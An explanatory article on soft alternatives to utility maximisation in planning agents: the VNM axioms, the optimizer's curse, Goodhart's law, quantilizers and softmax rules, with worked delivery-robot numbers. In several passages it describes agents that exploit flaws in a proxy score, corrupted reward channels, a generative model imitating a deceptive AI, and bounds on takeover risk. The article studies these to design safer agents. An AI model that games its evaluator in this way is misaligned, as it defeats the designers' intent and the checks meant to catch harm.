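# Alternatives to maximisation in planning agents, and what they cost in performance and coherence

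## What does a maximising planner do, and why replace it?

A planning agent is a natural or artificial system that predicts where its possible courses of action would lead and picks one by comparing the predictions. Decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy and economics, has a standard rule for doing this. The agent gives every outcome a number, called its utility. It then calculates each option's expected utility by weighting the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, and takes the option with the highest total. An agent that always does this is a maximiser. Computer scientists call the rule argmax, after the mathematical operation that returns the point at which a function is highest.

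The rule has a well-known justification in a theorem from the 1940s, but it is fragile because it depends on the scores being right. Some researchers have therefore proposed soft rules, which do not always take the highest-scoring option. A soft rule usually gives up some expected utility, and it may violate the axioms that the case for maximising relies on.

### One small planning problem

A delivery robot is at its depot with a parcel. It can hand the parcel to a neighbour, which is worth 5 and ends the job, or drive out to the street, which is worth −1. From the street it can take the main road, which reaches the customer for certain and is worth 8, or cut through an alley, which is quicker. If it takes the alley, there is a 0.8 probability that the delivery is worth 12 and a 0.2 probability that the robot jams and blocks a fire exit, which is worth −40.

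The depot and the street are states, and the moves open to the robot in each are its actions. A policy is a rule that fixes which action the robot takes in each state, so with two actions in each of two states there are four policies. The horizon is the number of steps ahead that a plan covers. The discount factor, γ, reduces the value of later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t. In this example, γ = 0.9.

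A maximiser solves the problem backwards. On the street the main road is worth 8 and the alley 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 40 = 1.6, so the street is worth 8 to a robot that will choose well there. Driving out is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, which beats the neighbour's 5. The robot drives out and takes the main road. In general, the value V of a state s is

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ],

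where r is the immediate reward and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′.

Changing either the horizon or the discount factor can change the robot's choice. With a horizon of one step, it compares 5 with −1 and goes to the neighbour. With γ = 0.7, driving out is worth only 4.6, so it also goes to the neighbour. Each change alters the sum the robot maximises, but it is still a maximiser.

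Four policies are easy to check, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the horizon. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences over twenty steps.

### What the axioms establish

Why weight by probability and add up, when the robot could just as well rank options by their worst outcome? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered in 1944 by starting from preferences instead of numbers. The objects of preference are lotteries, which yield each of several outcomes with a known probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out four axioms, which amount to the following:

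- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of a third lottery C leaves the ranking of A and B as it was.

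By the representation theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Such preferences have VNM coherence, named after von Neumann and Morgenstern. The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit. In the encyclopedia's example, someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 0.75.

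The continuity axiom bears most directly on catastrophes. It implies that, however bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it would be worth accepting for a modest gain. Many people reject this when the outcome is their own death and the gain is ten dollars, yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, they will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note, which carries a small risk of death.

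The theorem is more limited than its reputation suggests. It applies only where the probabilities are given, though Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem extends the result to agents who must rely on their own beliefs. It gives no common unit for comparing two agents' utilities. It also shows only that the agent's preferences look as if it were maximising something, and doesn't describe how the agent actually makes decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* make a similar point about Savage's theorem, that the derived utility function need not match what the agent actually desires, but add that a match may still be the best explanation.

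The axioms also don't dictate what to value. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, drawing on the researcher Rohin Shah, argues further that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. We therefore can't predict an agent's behaviour from coherence alone. We can begin to when we have reason to think that its utility depends on outcomes and not on the path taken to them, as it plausibly does when designers train a system by grading its results.

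### When the scores contain errors

The utility function itself may be wrong. The proxy utility is the function that designers give an agent to score its plans, and the true utility is the function they care about. Suppose the robot's designers forgot about the fire exit and scored a jam in the alley at 0. The alley's proxy score is now 9.6, above the main road's 8, so the maximiser drives out and takes the alley. This plan scores 7.64 by the proxy utility but only 0.44 by the true utility, while driving out and taking the main road would have scored 6.2.

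That robot has a single mistake, but random errors also do harm, even when they are too high as often as too low. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows this for decision analysts who estimate the value of several projects and recommend the best. Its simplest example, which the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* entry reproduces, has three options, each with a true value of exactly zero. The analyst's estimates are independent and unbiased, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three averages 0.85, because picking the maximum favours estimates that happen to be too high. Anyone who picks that option and believes its estimate should expect to be disappointed by 0.85.

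Noise inflates the top score more when the planner compares more options. For the same kind of noise, the top score averages 1.54 among ten equally good options, 2.04 among thirty, 3.24 among a thousand and about 4.9 among a million.

Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though more slowly than the original paper reported, because an error in its simulation model understated the disappointment. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts the expected disappointment at 0.54, not 0.22, when the true values of the three options lie one standard deviation apart. The analyst then picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At a separation of two standard deviations, the expected disappointment is 0.21 and the analyst picks the best option 92 per cent of the time.

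The statistician Andrew Gelman, who had studied the same bias independently, stresses that it makes a naive estimate of the result too high but doesn't lead the optimiser to make bad decisions (Gelman 2026, *The optimizer's curse*). In the example with three worthless options, the optimiser clearly didn't choose badly, since every option was equally good.

Inflated estimates matter more over several steps, because they can change an earlier decision. Gelman's example is a decision tree in which someone picks the better-looking option at each branch and then averages over the branches, so the inflation carries through to the value of the whole tree. A planner that works backwards does the same at every state. Suppose both of the robot's roads are worth exactly 8, each estimate has independent noise with standard deviation 1, and the neighbour's offer rises to 6.5. Driving out is truly worth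 6.2, so the neighbour is the better choice. But the higher of the two road estimates averages 8.56, which raises the average estimate for driving out to 6.71 and biases the planner towards that branch because it has more noisy options.

The statistical remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and pull it towards the value expected beforehand. Smith and Winkler used a version of this, as did Gelman's group. If true values vary around zero with variance 1, an option that scores 2 with noise of variance 1 has an expected value of 1. One that scores 3 with noise of variance 3 has an expected value of only 0.75, so the correction reverses their ranking. If the assumptions about the prior and the noise are correct, the disappointment disappears on average, and maximising the corrected scores is safe. But the corrected scores depend on those assumptions, and a wide enough search will find the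 plans for which they are wrong.

### When the search finds the flaw

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people use it as a target. Suppose an agent has a million possible plans and scores them with a proxy for their true value. All but one have true values spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the proxy scores them correctly. The remaining plan exploits a flaw in the proxy, so it scores 1,000 although its true value is −10,000. The agent draws some number of plans at random and carries out the one with the highest proxy score.

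| Plans considered | Chance of meeting the flawed plan | Expected proxy utility | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 19.9 | −90 |
| 1,000,000 | certain | 1,000 | −10,000 |

A little search helps a great deal, but further search keeps raising the proxy score while the true value collapses. The proxy is right about 999,999 plans in a million, but this accuracy doesn't help a full maximiser, because it picks the one plan the proxy gets wrong. These numbers are invented, and the harm would be much smaller if the flaw reduced the true value by only 20. The case for soft rules is therefore strongest where the worst errors are both rare and very large.

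One argument against maximising concerns the agent's design, not only the evaluator's accuracy. Suppose one part of an agent proposes plans and another evaluates them. If the proposer's only job is to find the plan the evaluator rates highest, a plan that exploits an error in the evaluator serves as well as one that deserves its rating, and is often easier to find. The design then has one component searching for errors in another, so the evaluator must be correct on every plan the proposer could produce, including the strangest. This is much harder than being correct on the plans people normally consider, and a more sophisticated evaluator would still have errors, just different ones. On this view, an agent that aims for high evaluations of its deliveries has a different goal from one that aims to make deliveries, even if the two usually behave alike.

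The argument against maximising applies to search over a rich space of plans, but it is weak when an agent picks from a short list that someone has already checked. A person who thinks of three plans and follows the one that feels best is only slightly exposed to the optimizer's curse. Some utility functions would also be safe to maximise if someone could specify them.

Defenders of maximising reply that, between two agents with equal resources, the one that searches harder for the best plan should win. Critics answer that a maximiser wastes effort because it must keep its own search from exploiting errors in its evaluations. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task, and neither side can settle the question by argument alone.

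### Changing the rule or changing the goal

Mild optimisation, or soft optimisation, means doing a job adequately without trying to get the highest possible score. *Mild optimization*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, gives the example of an AI system whose task is to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser would stop once the car was painted.

Altering the utility function is not enough to get this behaviour, as the entry shows with two examples. The first caps the utility at 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. A maximiser still ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance, so it keeps spending resources to make success more certain. The second subtracts a penalty for side effects. The maximiser then pushes the measured side effects as close to zero as it can, and any subtle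 flaw in the measure becomes a new weak point. Both changes may be worth making, but the planner still searches just as hard for the highest score. LessWrong recommends combining a mild rule with a low-impact goal, since a plan found without much effort can still be destructive.

Soft rules keep the same scores but change how the agent uses them to choose a plan. A quantilizer samples at random from the top-scoring fraction of a base distribution, which is a probability distribution over plans that people trust to be acceptably safe, such as an imitation of human behaviour. A softmax rule chooses better plans with higher probability but gives every plan some chance. A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set threshold, and a related rule aims for a target value and tries not to exceed it. Another proposal is to shorten the planning horizon, though the planner still maximises over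 the steps it counts.

Several of these rules need a measure of how far a policy has moved from its base distribution. The usual one is the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler. For a policy π and a base distribution p it is

D(π ‖ p) = Σ π(a) × ln( π(a) / p(a) ),

the average, over the actions the policy takes, of the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes them. If the base distribution splits evenly between the robot's two roads, a policy that takes the main road nine times in ten has a divergence of 0.37, and one that always takes it has ln 2, or 0.69. A maximiser that picks one plan from a million equally likely ones reaches 13.8. If the policy ever does something to which the base distribution gives no chance at all, the divergence is infinite. The measure is blind to direction, though: always taking the alley also scores 0.69.

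### The two prices

An agent's performance cost is the expected utility it loses compared with a maximiser, and it depends on whether one counts proxy utility or true utility. Suppose the robot on the street tosses a coin to choose between the main road and the alley. The flawed proxy scores the main road at 8 and the alley at 9.6, so the coin toss yields 8.8 in proxy utility, 0.8 less than the maximiser gets. In true utility the coin toss yields 4.8, which is 3.2 more than the maximiser gets by taking the alley. If the designers had scored the fire exit properly, the maximiser would have taken the main road for 8, and the coin toss would have yielded 3.2 less. A soft rule can therefore never beat a maximiser that computes its scores exactly when both are measured in proxy utility, but it can do better or worse in true utility, depending on the size of the flaw.

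The loss of coherence is harder to assess, because it depends on what counts as a preference. Some economists identify preferences with choice behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that preferences are then automatically complete, since the agent must choose something. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, which means they can be incomplete. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between two roads might be indifferent between them, have no view about them, or clearly prefer one and randomise anyway. The difference usually matters because of money pumps, which are sequences of individually acceptable choices that leave the agent worse off than another available sequence.

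A planner can also be coherent and still perform very badly. A robot that always takes the road with the lowest expected utility satisfies all four axioms, because it maximises the negative of the score.

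## What does sampling from the best few per cent guarantee?

Among soft rules, the quantilizer has the clearest guarantee. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* describes her motivating case, an AI system that has to make money on the stock market. A maximiser with that goal has no reason to avoid causing a crash along the way. A quantilizer might have no reason to either, but there is a limit to how much likelier it is to cause a crash than the people it imitates.

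### The rule

A q-quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution p by expected proxy utility. It keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the probability, and then draws one at random in the original proportions. An action above the cut-off therefore has probability

Q(a) = p(a) / q,

and an action below it has probability zero. If an action straddles the cut-off, it gets whatever probability remains. With q = 1 the agent simply imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches a maximiser that can only take actions the base distribution sometimes takes.

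The fraction q is a share of the total probability, not of the number of options on the list. Otherwise a dangerous plan could crowd out the rest if the list contained a thousand trivially different versions of it.

Suppose the delivery robot learns from human couriers, who give the parcel to the neighbour 40 per cent of the time, take the main road 58 per cent of the time and cut through the alley 2 per cent of the time. These plans score 5, 6.2 and 7.64 on the flawed proxy, but the alley plan has a true value of only 0.44.

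| q | Chance of taking the alley | Expected proxy utility | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 2% | 5.75 | 5.60 |
| 0.6 | 3.3% | 6.25 | 6.01 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 6.34 | 5.62 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 6.78 | 3.90 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 7.64 | 0.44 |

Moderate selection helps by removing the mediocre plan. Stricter selection mostly makes the robot more likely to take the alley, and at q = 0.02 it behaves exactly like the maximiser.

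### Why the bound holds

An action's hidden cost, c(a), is the amount by which the proxy overstates its true utility. Assume for now that it is never negative. By the definition of the rule, an action above the cut-off has probability p(a)/q, one at the cut-off has at most that, and one below has none. So for every action

Q(a) ≤ p(a) / q.

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

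Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) × c(a).

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, which is 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions carry the cost. In the robot example, the alley has a hidden cost of 7.2, so the couriers incur 0.144 on average and the 0.2-quantilizer incurs 0.72, which is five times as much and the most the bound allows.

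No rule that offers the same protection can achieve higher expected proxy utility than a quantilizer. Suppose a rule S must keep its expected hidden cost within 1/q times the base level, whatever the hidden costs turn out to be. If one action a has a hidden cost of 1 and every other action has none, S must satisfy S(a) ≤ p(a)/q, where p(a) is the probability of a under the base distribution. Any action might be the costly one, so this cap applies to every action. S gets the most proxy utility by giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The chosen actions make up the top fraction q of the base distribution, which is what a quantilizer samples from.

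The proof also shows why the agent has to randomise. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that, when actions vary continuously, there is no guarantee for an agent that instead takes the action with the highest combined reward for scoring well and acting like a person. Each exact action then has probability zero under the base distribution, so the agent could choose one that does unlimited harm that the demonstrations would never reveal.

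### How hard to select

Let k be the expected hidden cost under the base distribution. A quantilizer's expected true utility is at least its expected proxy utility minus k/q. Lowering q raises the expected proxy utility but also raises k/q, the upper bound on the quantilizer's expected hidden cost.

An illustration, whose numbers come from neither Taylor nor Carey, shows where the balance lies. Suppose that under the base distribution proxy utility is uniform between 0 and 1. The top fraction q then averages 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed true utility is

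1 − q/2 − k/q.

The guarantee, 1 − q/2 − k/q, has derivative −1/2 + k/q² with respect to q, which is zero at q = √(2k). The guarantee at that point is 1 − √(2k). If k = 0.02, the best q is 0.2 and the guarantee is 0.8.

| q | Expected proxy utility | Largest possible expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
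| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| towards 0 (maximiser) | towards 1 | no limit | none |

The 0.2-quantilizer scores 0.1 lower in proxy utility than a maximiser. If the proxy is perfect, this loss brings no benefit.

The guarantee describes the worst case, in which all the hidden cost sits in the top 20 per cent of the ranking. If hidden cost were unrelated to proxy score, the 0.2-quantilizer would have only the base level of hidden cost, 0.02, and achieve 0.88. Selecting from a smaller top fraction would then do even better. The bound is therefore most useful when there is reason to fear that errors cluster among the high scores, as there usually is with a powerful search.

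An approximate estimate of k is good enough in this example. Suppose the designers set q = 0.2 and k is really 0.08, four times their estimate. The guarantee falls to 0.5, while the best choice, q = 0.4, would have given 0.6. If k is really 0.005, a quarter of their estimate, they get 0.875 where the best choice would have given 0.9. Once k reaches 0.5, the best guarantee comes from imitation without any selection.

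A similar square root appears in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that learn from a reward signal that is wrong in some states. Its quantilising agent chooses at random among states whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ. If m of n states are corrupt, and a fraction 1 − δ of the states reach the threshold, the best threshold is 1 − √(m/n). With one corrupt state in a hundred, the best threshold is 0.9. At most one in ten of the states that reach it is then corrupt, so the agent averages at least 0.81 even if the corrupt states are worth nothing.

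### When plans can be better than they look

The analysis so far has assumed that the proxy can only overstate an action's value. Carey drops this assumption by adding a hidden term, which may be positive or negative, to the proxy utility. The demonstrations must still be adequate, meaning that the hidden term averages at least −k under the base distribution. A quantilizer's guarantee then depends on how positive and how negative the hidden term can be.

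If the hidden term never exceeds some limit c, the quantilizer still gives the best guarantee, but that guarantee is lower by c(1 − q)/q. It is lower because the average over the demonstrations may look harmless when many ordinary actions are slightly better than the proxy indicates and a few are much worse. A quantilizer that discards the ordinary actions loses their hidden benefits but keeps the harm. In the example with k = 0.02, allowing hidden benefits of up to 0.1 moves the best q from 0.2 to 0.49 and cuts the guarantee from 0.8 to 0.61.

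If the hidden term instead has no upper limit but can't fall below −c, a maximiser is guaranteed the highest proxy score minus c, and an imitator is guaranteed the average proxy score minus k. With c = 0.3 in the same example, the maximiser is guaranteed 0.7, the imitator 0.48, and a 0.2-quantilizer only 0.6. With c = 2, the maximiser's guarantee falls to −1 and imitation is clearly best. Carey's theorem as stated is too strong, because it implies that no strategy can beat either guarantee, yet the maximiser beats the imitator's whenever c is small. The proof does support the claim that no strategy beats the better of the two guarantees, which is enough to rule out quantilizing as the best choice.

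If the hidden term can be arbitrarily large in either direction, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. For example, a base distribution might split evenly between two actions while the agent takes the first 60 per cent of the time. If the hidden term is −1,000 for the first action and +1,000 for the second, the base distribution averages zero and the agent averages −200. Scaling up both terms makes the agent's loss arbitrarily large.

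For a narrow task with a clear ceiling, such as delivering a parcel, plans can plausibly be much worse than they look but not much better. This asymmetry is harder to defend for an agent whose actions have large and lasting effects. Even ordinary human actions may do great good or great harm through long chains of unforeseeable consequences. If each action has a hidden effect of +100 or −100 with equal probability, the average effect is zero, but the expected harm is 50. A 0.1-quantilizer's bound on expected harm is ten times that, or 500, which is useless because no action can do more than 100. MIRI lists this among the known weaknesses of quantilizers.

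Carey's conditions are sufficient for a guarantee but not necessary for good results. In simulated games, Carey's trained quantilizers outperformed maximisers even where the theory gave no guarantee.

### Measuring the proxy's errors

To use the formula, designers need a value for k. They can find one by drawing plans from the base distribution, having people judge them carefully and comparing the judgements with the proxy scores. If the average size of the error is at most k, the rule with the best worst case is always a quantilizer. For example, if both utilities lie between 0 and 1 and 10,000 checked plans show an average error of 0.0075, a standard statistical inequality puts the true average below 0.02 with 95 per cent confidence. That justifies q = 0.2 in the uniform example.

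An error that looks small on a scale from 0 to 1 can be large in the original units. In the example with a million plans, true values ran from −10,000 for the flawed plan to 10 for the best. If the scale covers that whole range, an error of 0.02 equals about 200 of the original units, twenty times the value of the best plan. A check of 10,000 random plans would miss the flawed one 99 per cent of the time. Measurement works well for common errors of moderate size, but it is likely to miss the rare, very large errors that make the strongest case for soft rules.

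A more elaborate proposal replaces the single proxy score with a probability distribution over possible utility functions, so the agent can be confident about familiar plans and unsure about strange ones. The designers test the distribution by checking how much probability density φ it gave to each plan's actual utility. The loss on a plan is −ln φ, which is largest for confident mistakes. Suppose there is a generalisation bound B, which limits the average loss on new plans drawn from the base distribution, the same source as the training data.

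The argument that bounded the hidden cost also bounds this loss. If no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, the average loss can rise to at most (B + C)/q − C, where C is a constant large enough that the loss plus C is never negative. For each way of choosing plans, the agent finds the worst utility function compatible with that limit. It then adopts the way whose worst case is best. The agent selects harder when the proxy is more reliable, and nobody has to pick q by hand.

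The approach depends on a good bound, and bounds derived from theory alone tend to be loose. For one classifier of handwritten digits, theory guaranteed an error of at most about 16 per cent, when the actual error was about 1.8 per cent. If k were overestimated by the same factor in the uniform example, the designers would choose q = 0.57 instead of 0.19, and the value they could guarantee would fall from 0.81 to 0.43. They would also be constantly tempted to lower q, because they would see the score rise with each small reduction but would not see the risk increase.

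### Should the agent also discard the very best plans?

Under the original assumptions, it is a mistake to guard against suspicious extreme scores by leaving out the top 5 per cent and sampling from, say, the 75th to the 95th percentile. The hidden cost could lie anywhere, so the agent is as exposed to it as if it had sampled from the top 20 per cent. In the uniform example, the average proxy score falls from 0.9 to 0.85 and the guarantee from 0.8 to 0.75.

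Discarding the highest-scoring plans makes sense when there is specific evidence that the errors are among them. In the million-plan example, a 0.01-quantilizer has one chance in 10,000 of picking the flawed plan, which reduces the expected true value of its choice to 8.95. An agent that discards the top 0.1 per cent and samples from the next 1 per cent never picks the flawed plan and averages 9.94. The proposal that uses a distribution over utility functions sometimes produces such a cut-off without specifying one, because the agent avoids high-scoring plans whose value is too uncertain.

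An agent that knew exactly how the true values and the errors were distributed would not need to randomise. It could calculate which percentile has the highest expected true utility and always take the plan there. But when errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large ones are not especially rare, small mistakes about those distributions can change the answer a great deal. The plain quantilizer gives up some value so that it does not need to know the distributions.

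### Where the base distribution comes from

The guarantee is relative to p, so a quantilizer is only as safe as the distribution it samples from. Taylor suggested weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) considers the obvious way to do this today, which is to train a generative model on human behaviour. Such a model produces new samples that resemble its training data, as a language model does with text. The designers would prompt it to describe how a good person would carry out the task, and the quantilizer would select among its answers.

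Sampling this way is simple, even though LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design. The agent draws N actions, scores them and picks one at random from the best qN. This keeps the cap exactly. An action a is expected to appear N × p(a) times among the draws, and each appearance has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being picked, so the action's total probability is at most p(a)/q.

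Trusting the model is much harder. The prompt asks for a good person, but the model may produce someone who merely believes they are good. Its training text may include fiction, in which people act more dramatically than in life. Jermyn also worries that some of a great many draws will imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a capable human. If the model is ten times as likely as real people to take a harmful action, a 0.1-quantilizer based on it can be a hundred times as likely as they are to take it.

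A perfect model causes a different problem. It might predict almost with certainty what a person would do in a given situation, which leaves the quantilizer nothing to select from. A worse model gives more variety, but the variety reflects the model's errors more than human behaviour. One suggested remedy is to collect decisions under slightly different circumstances, for instance by reordering the options or supposing that the person had just thought of a random word. This works when the variation is irrelevant to the choice, so changing the room's temperature would be a poor way to generate decisions about whether to wear a coat.

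### Hard tasks

Suppose the base distribution succeeds at a task with probability s, and the proxy ranks every success above every failure. A quantilizer with q larger than s then succeeds with probability s/q, so near-certain success requires q to be about s. If the base distribution succeeds half the time, q = 0.5 is enough, and the hidden cost at most doubles. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, q has to be about one in a million, and the hidden cost may be up to a million times the base level.

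Take a base distribution that causes a disaster once in a billion attempts.

| Base success rate | q needed | Draws needed to find one success, on average | Limit on the chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.000000001 | 1 billion | none |

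Selection is safe when the base distribution succeeds far more often than it causes disasters, and it offers no protection when successes and disasters are equally rare. Jermyn gives the example of a model that acts like a random good person, which is very unlikely to take over the world but also very unlikely to solve open problems in quantum chemistry. Using selection to make a solution more likely also loosens the limit on the probability of a takeover.

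The table shows limits, not predictions. A task can be hard for people without its solutions being dangerous, and then a quantilizer with a tiny q might do no harm, but the guarantee is the same whether or not the solutions are dangerous. Some pessimism is reasonable, though, because plans that achieve extraordinary results often involve extraordinary means, such as acquiring a great deal of money or control, and a proxy that measures only results would rank those plans at the top.

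Designers can avoid a tiny q by improving the base distribution. Random motor signals would almost never get the delivery robot out of its depot, so a quantilizer would need an extremely small q to find a delivery among them. With recordings of skilled remote operators as the base, it would need hardly any selection. Asking a generative model to imitate unusually capable people has a similar effect, but it also changes the distribution that people have to trust. Taylor's paper includes a variant called targeted impact. MIRI says this variant limits the agent's impact only within a restricted domain, and so may gain much of the benefit of maximising without a proportional cost. Jermyn could not see where the improvement comes from, because the variant seemed to lead to the same sampling rule.

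Jermyn doubts that quantilizers add much to generative models, because any gain in power comes with a matching loss of safety and they take a lot of computation. One reply is that quantilizers should be compared with maximisers instead. On a task that people already succeed at fairly often, a quantilizer gets better results than imitation and has a known limit on the extra risk, which a maximiser lacks. That limit is for a single decision, and it can become much weaker when the rule is applied afresh at every step of a long plan.

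### Is a quantilizer just an optimiser with a short output?

According to one sceptical argument, a q-quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect optimiser that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. This is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and about 20 bits for q = 10⁻⁶. Many researchers had already considered restricting a powerful AI's output to make it safe, and had not found this sufficient, so by this argument quantilizers are no better.

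The case for equivalence has two parts. Suppose an optimiser can specify any strategy that takes n bits to describe. If the base distribution gives each such strategy a probability of at least about 2⁻ⁿ, as it would if it sampled random computer programs and favoured shorter ones, then the strategy the optimiser chooses falls within the top 2⁻ⁿ or so of the distribution. A quantilizer with a slightly smaller q will do at least as well. Conversely, a numbered list of a few times 2ⁿ random draws from the base distribution will almost certainly contain a strategy from the top 2⁻ⁿ. The optimiser can specify that strategy by its number, using little more than n bits.

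The second half of the claim is about right for proxy scores, to within a few bits. In the uniform example, a 0.1-quantilizer averages 0.95, while an optimiser that picks the best of 10 draws averages 0.91. One more bit gives the optimiser 20 draws and raises its average to 0.952. The gap is larger on a task where the base distribution succeeds once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with q at one in a million always succeeds, but the best of a million draws is a success only 63 per cent of the time. Two more bits, or four million draws, raise this to 98 per cent.

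The first half of the argument fails for the base distributions that anyone would want to use. A distribution that imitates human couriers does not give every short computer program a reasonable probability. If no courier would run a particular 20-bit program, no quantilizer over couriers can choose it, but an optimiser with a 20-bit output can. Restricting an optimiser to a few bits of output is safe only if every option it can select is fairly safe. Using two bits to choose among four plans from ordinary couriers can't do much damage, but it could if one of the four options were launching a missile. So the sceptical conclusion doesn't follow, although the argument shows how little optimisation a moderate q provides.

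A further limitation of measuring selection in bits is that a policy can diverge less from the base distribution than a quantilizer does and still be far more dangerous. A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is ln(1/q) nats, which is the same quantity in different units, or 1.61 for q = 0.2. For example, a policy might follow the base distribution nine times in ten and otherwise carry out one particular plan that the base distribution would choose once in ten million attempts. Its divergence is only about 1.29, but it makes that plan a million times as likely, while the 0.2-quantilizer could make it at most five times as likely.

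## What does it cost to choose better plans more often but not always?

A quantilizer rejects every plan below its cut-off and treats the plans above it alike, however far apart their scores are. The softmax rule has no cut-off. It multiplies each plan's probability under the base distribution p by an exponential of the plan's proxy utility U:

σ(a) = p(a) × exp(βU(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(a) × exp(βU(a)).

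Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The sharpness parameter β sets how strongly scores affect the agent's choice. At β = 0 the agent samples from the base distribution, and as β grows it approaches a maximiser limited to actions that have nonzero probability under the base distribution.

### The trade-off behind the formula

The exponential looks arbitrary, but it is the exact solution to a simple problem. Suppose an agent wants high expected utility but pays a penalty for moving away from the base distribution. It looks for the policy π with the highest value of

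F(π) = Σ π(a) × U(a) − (1/β) × D(π ‖ p),

where D is the KL divergence. Taking logarithms in the definition of σ gives U(a) = (1/β) × [ln(σ(a)/p(a)) + ln Z]. If we substitute this into F, the terms in p cancel and leave

F(π) = (1/β) × ln Z − (1/β) × D(π ‖ σ).

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and σ are the same. F is therefore highest at the softmax policy, where it equals (1/β) × ln Z. The rule conflicts with the independence axiom because the penalty isn't linear in the probabilities.

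For the robot that learns from human couriers and uses the flawed proxy, the rule gives these results.

| β | Chance of taking the alley | Expected proxy utility | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (imitation) | 2% | 5.75 | 5.60 |
| 0.25 | 3.2% | 5.85 | 5.62 |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 5.96 | 5.61 |
| 1 | 11% | 6.17 | 5.40 |
| 2 | 37% | 6.68 | 4.05 |
| 5 | 98% | 7.61 | 0.56 |

The softmax robot hardly improves on the couriers before the alley starts to dominate. At β = 0.25 it takes the alley about as often as the 0.6-quantilizer, which achieved a true utility of 6.01. The quantilizer does better because it mostly avoids leaving the parcel with the neighbour, a mediocre plan that the softmax robot still chooses a third of the time.

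The rule also depends on the units of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, whereas a quantilizer's behaviour would not change because it uses only the ranking.

### Divergence as the price of thinking

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) justifies the penalty on divergence as the cost of working out what to do. It models deliberation as a search in which the agent draws options at random until one lands in a target set. If each draw succeeds with probability P, the search takes 1/P draws on average. The paper requires the cost of a search to vary continuously with P, to fall as P rises, and to add up when the agent narrows the options in stages. Only a logarithm meets all three conditions, so the cost must be (1/β) × ln(1/P). Applying this cost to an agent that moves from one set of choice probabilities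 to another gives the penalty in F.

The model includes a procedure for following the softmax rule exactly. The agent draws a plan from p and accepts it with probability exp(β × [U(a) − U*]), where U* is the highest score any plan could have. If it rejects the plan, it draws again. The average number of draws is exp(βU*)/Z, which is also the largest factor by which the rule can multiply any plan's probability. At β = 1, the delivery robot needs 5.4 draws on average, and the alley becomes 5.4 times as likely as it was among the couriers.

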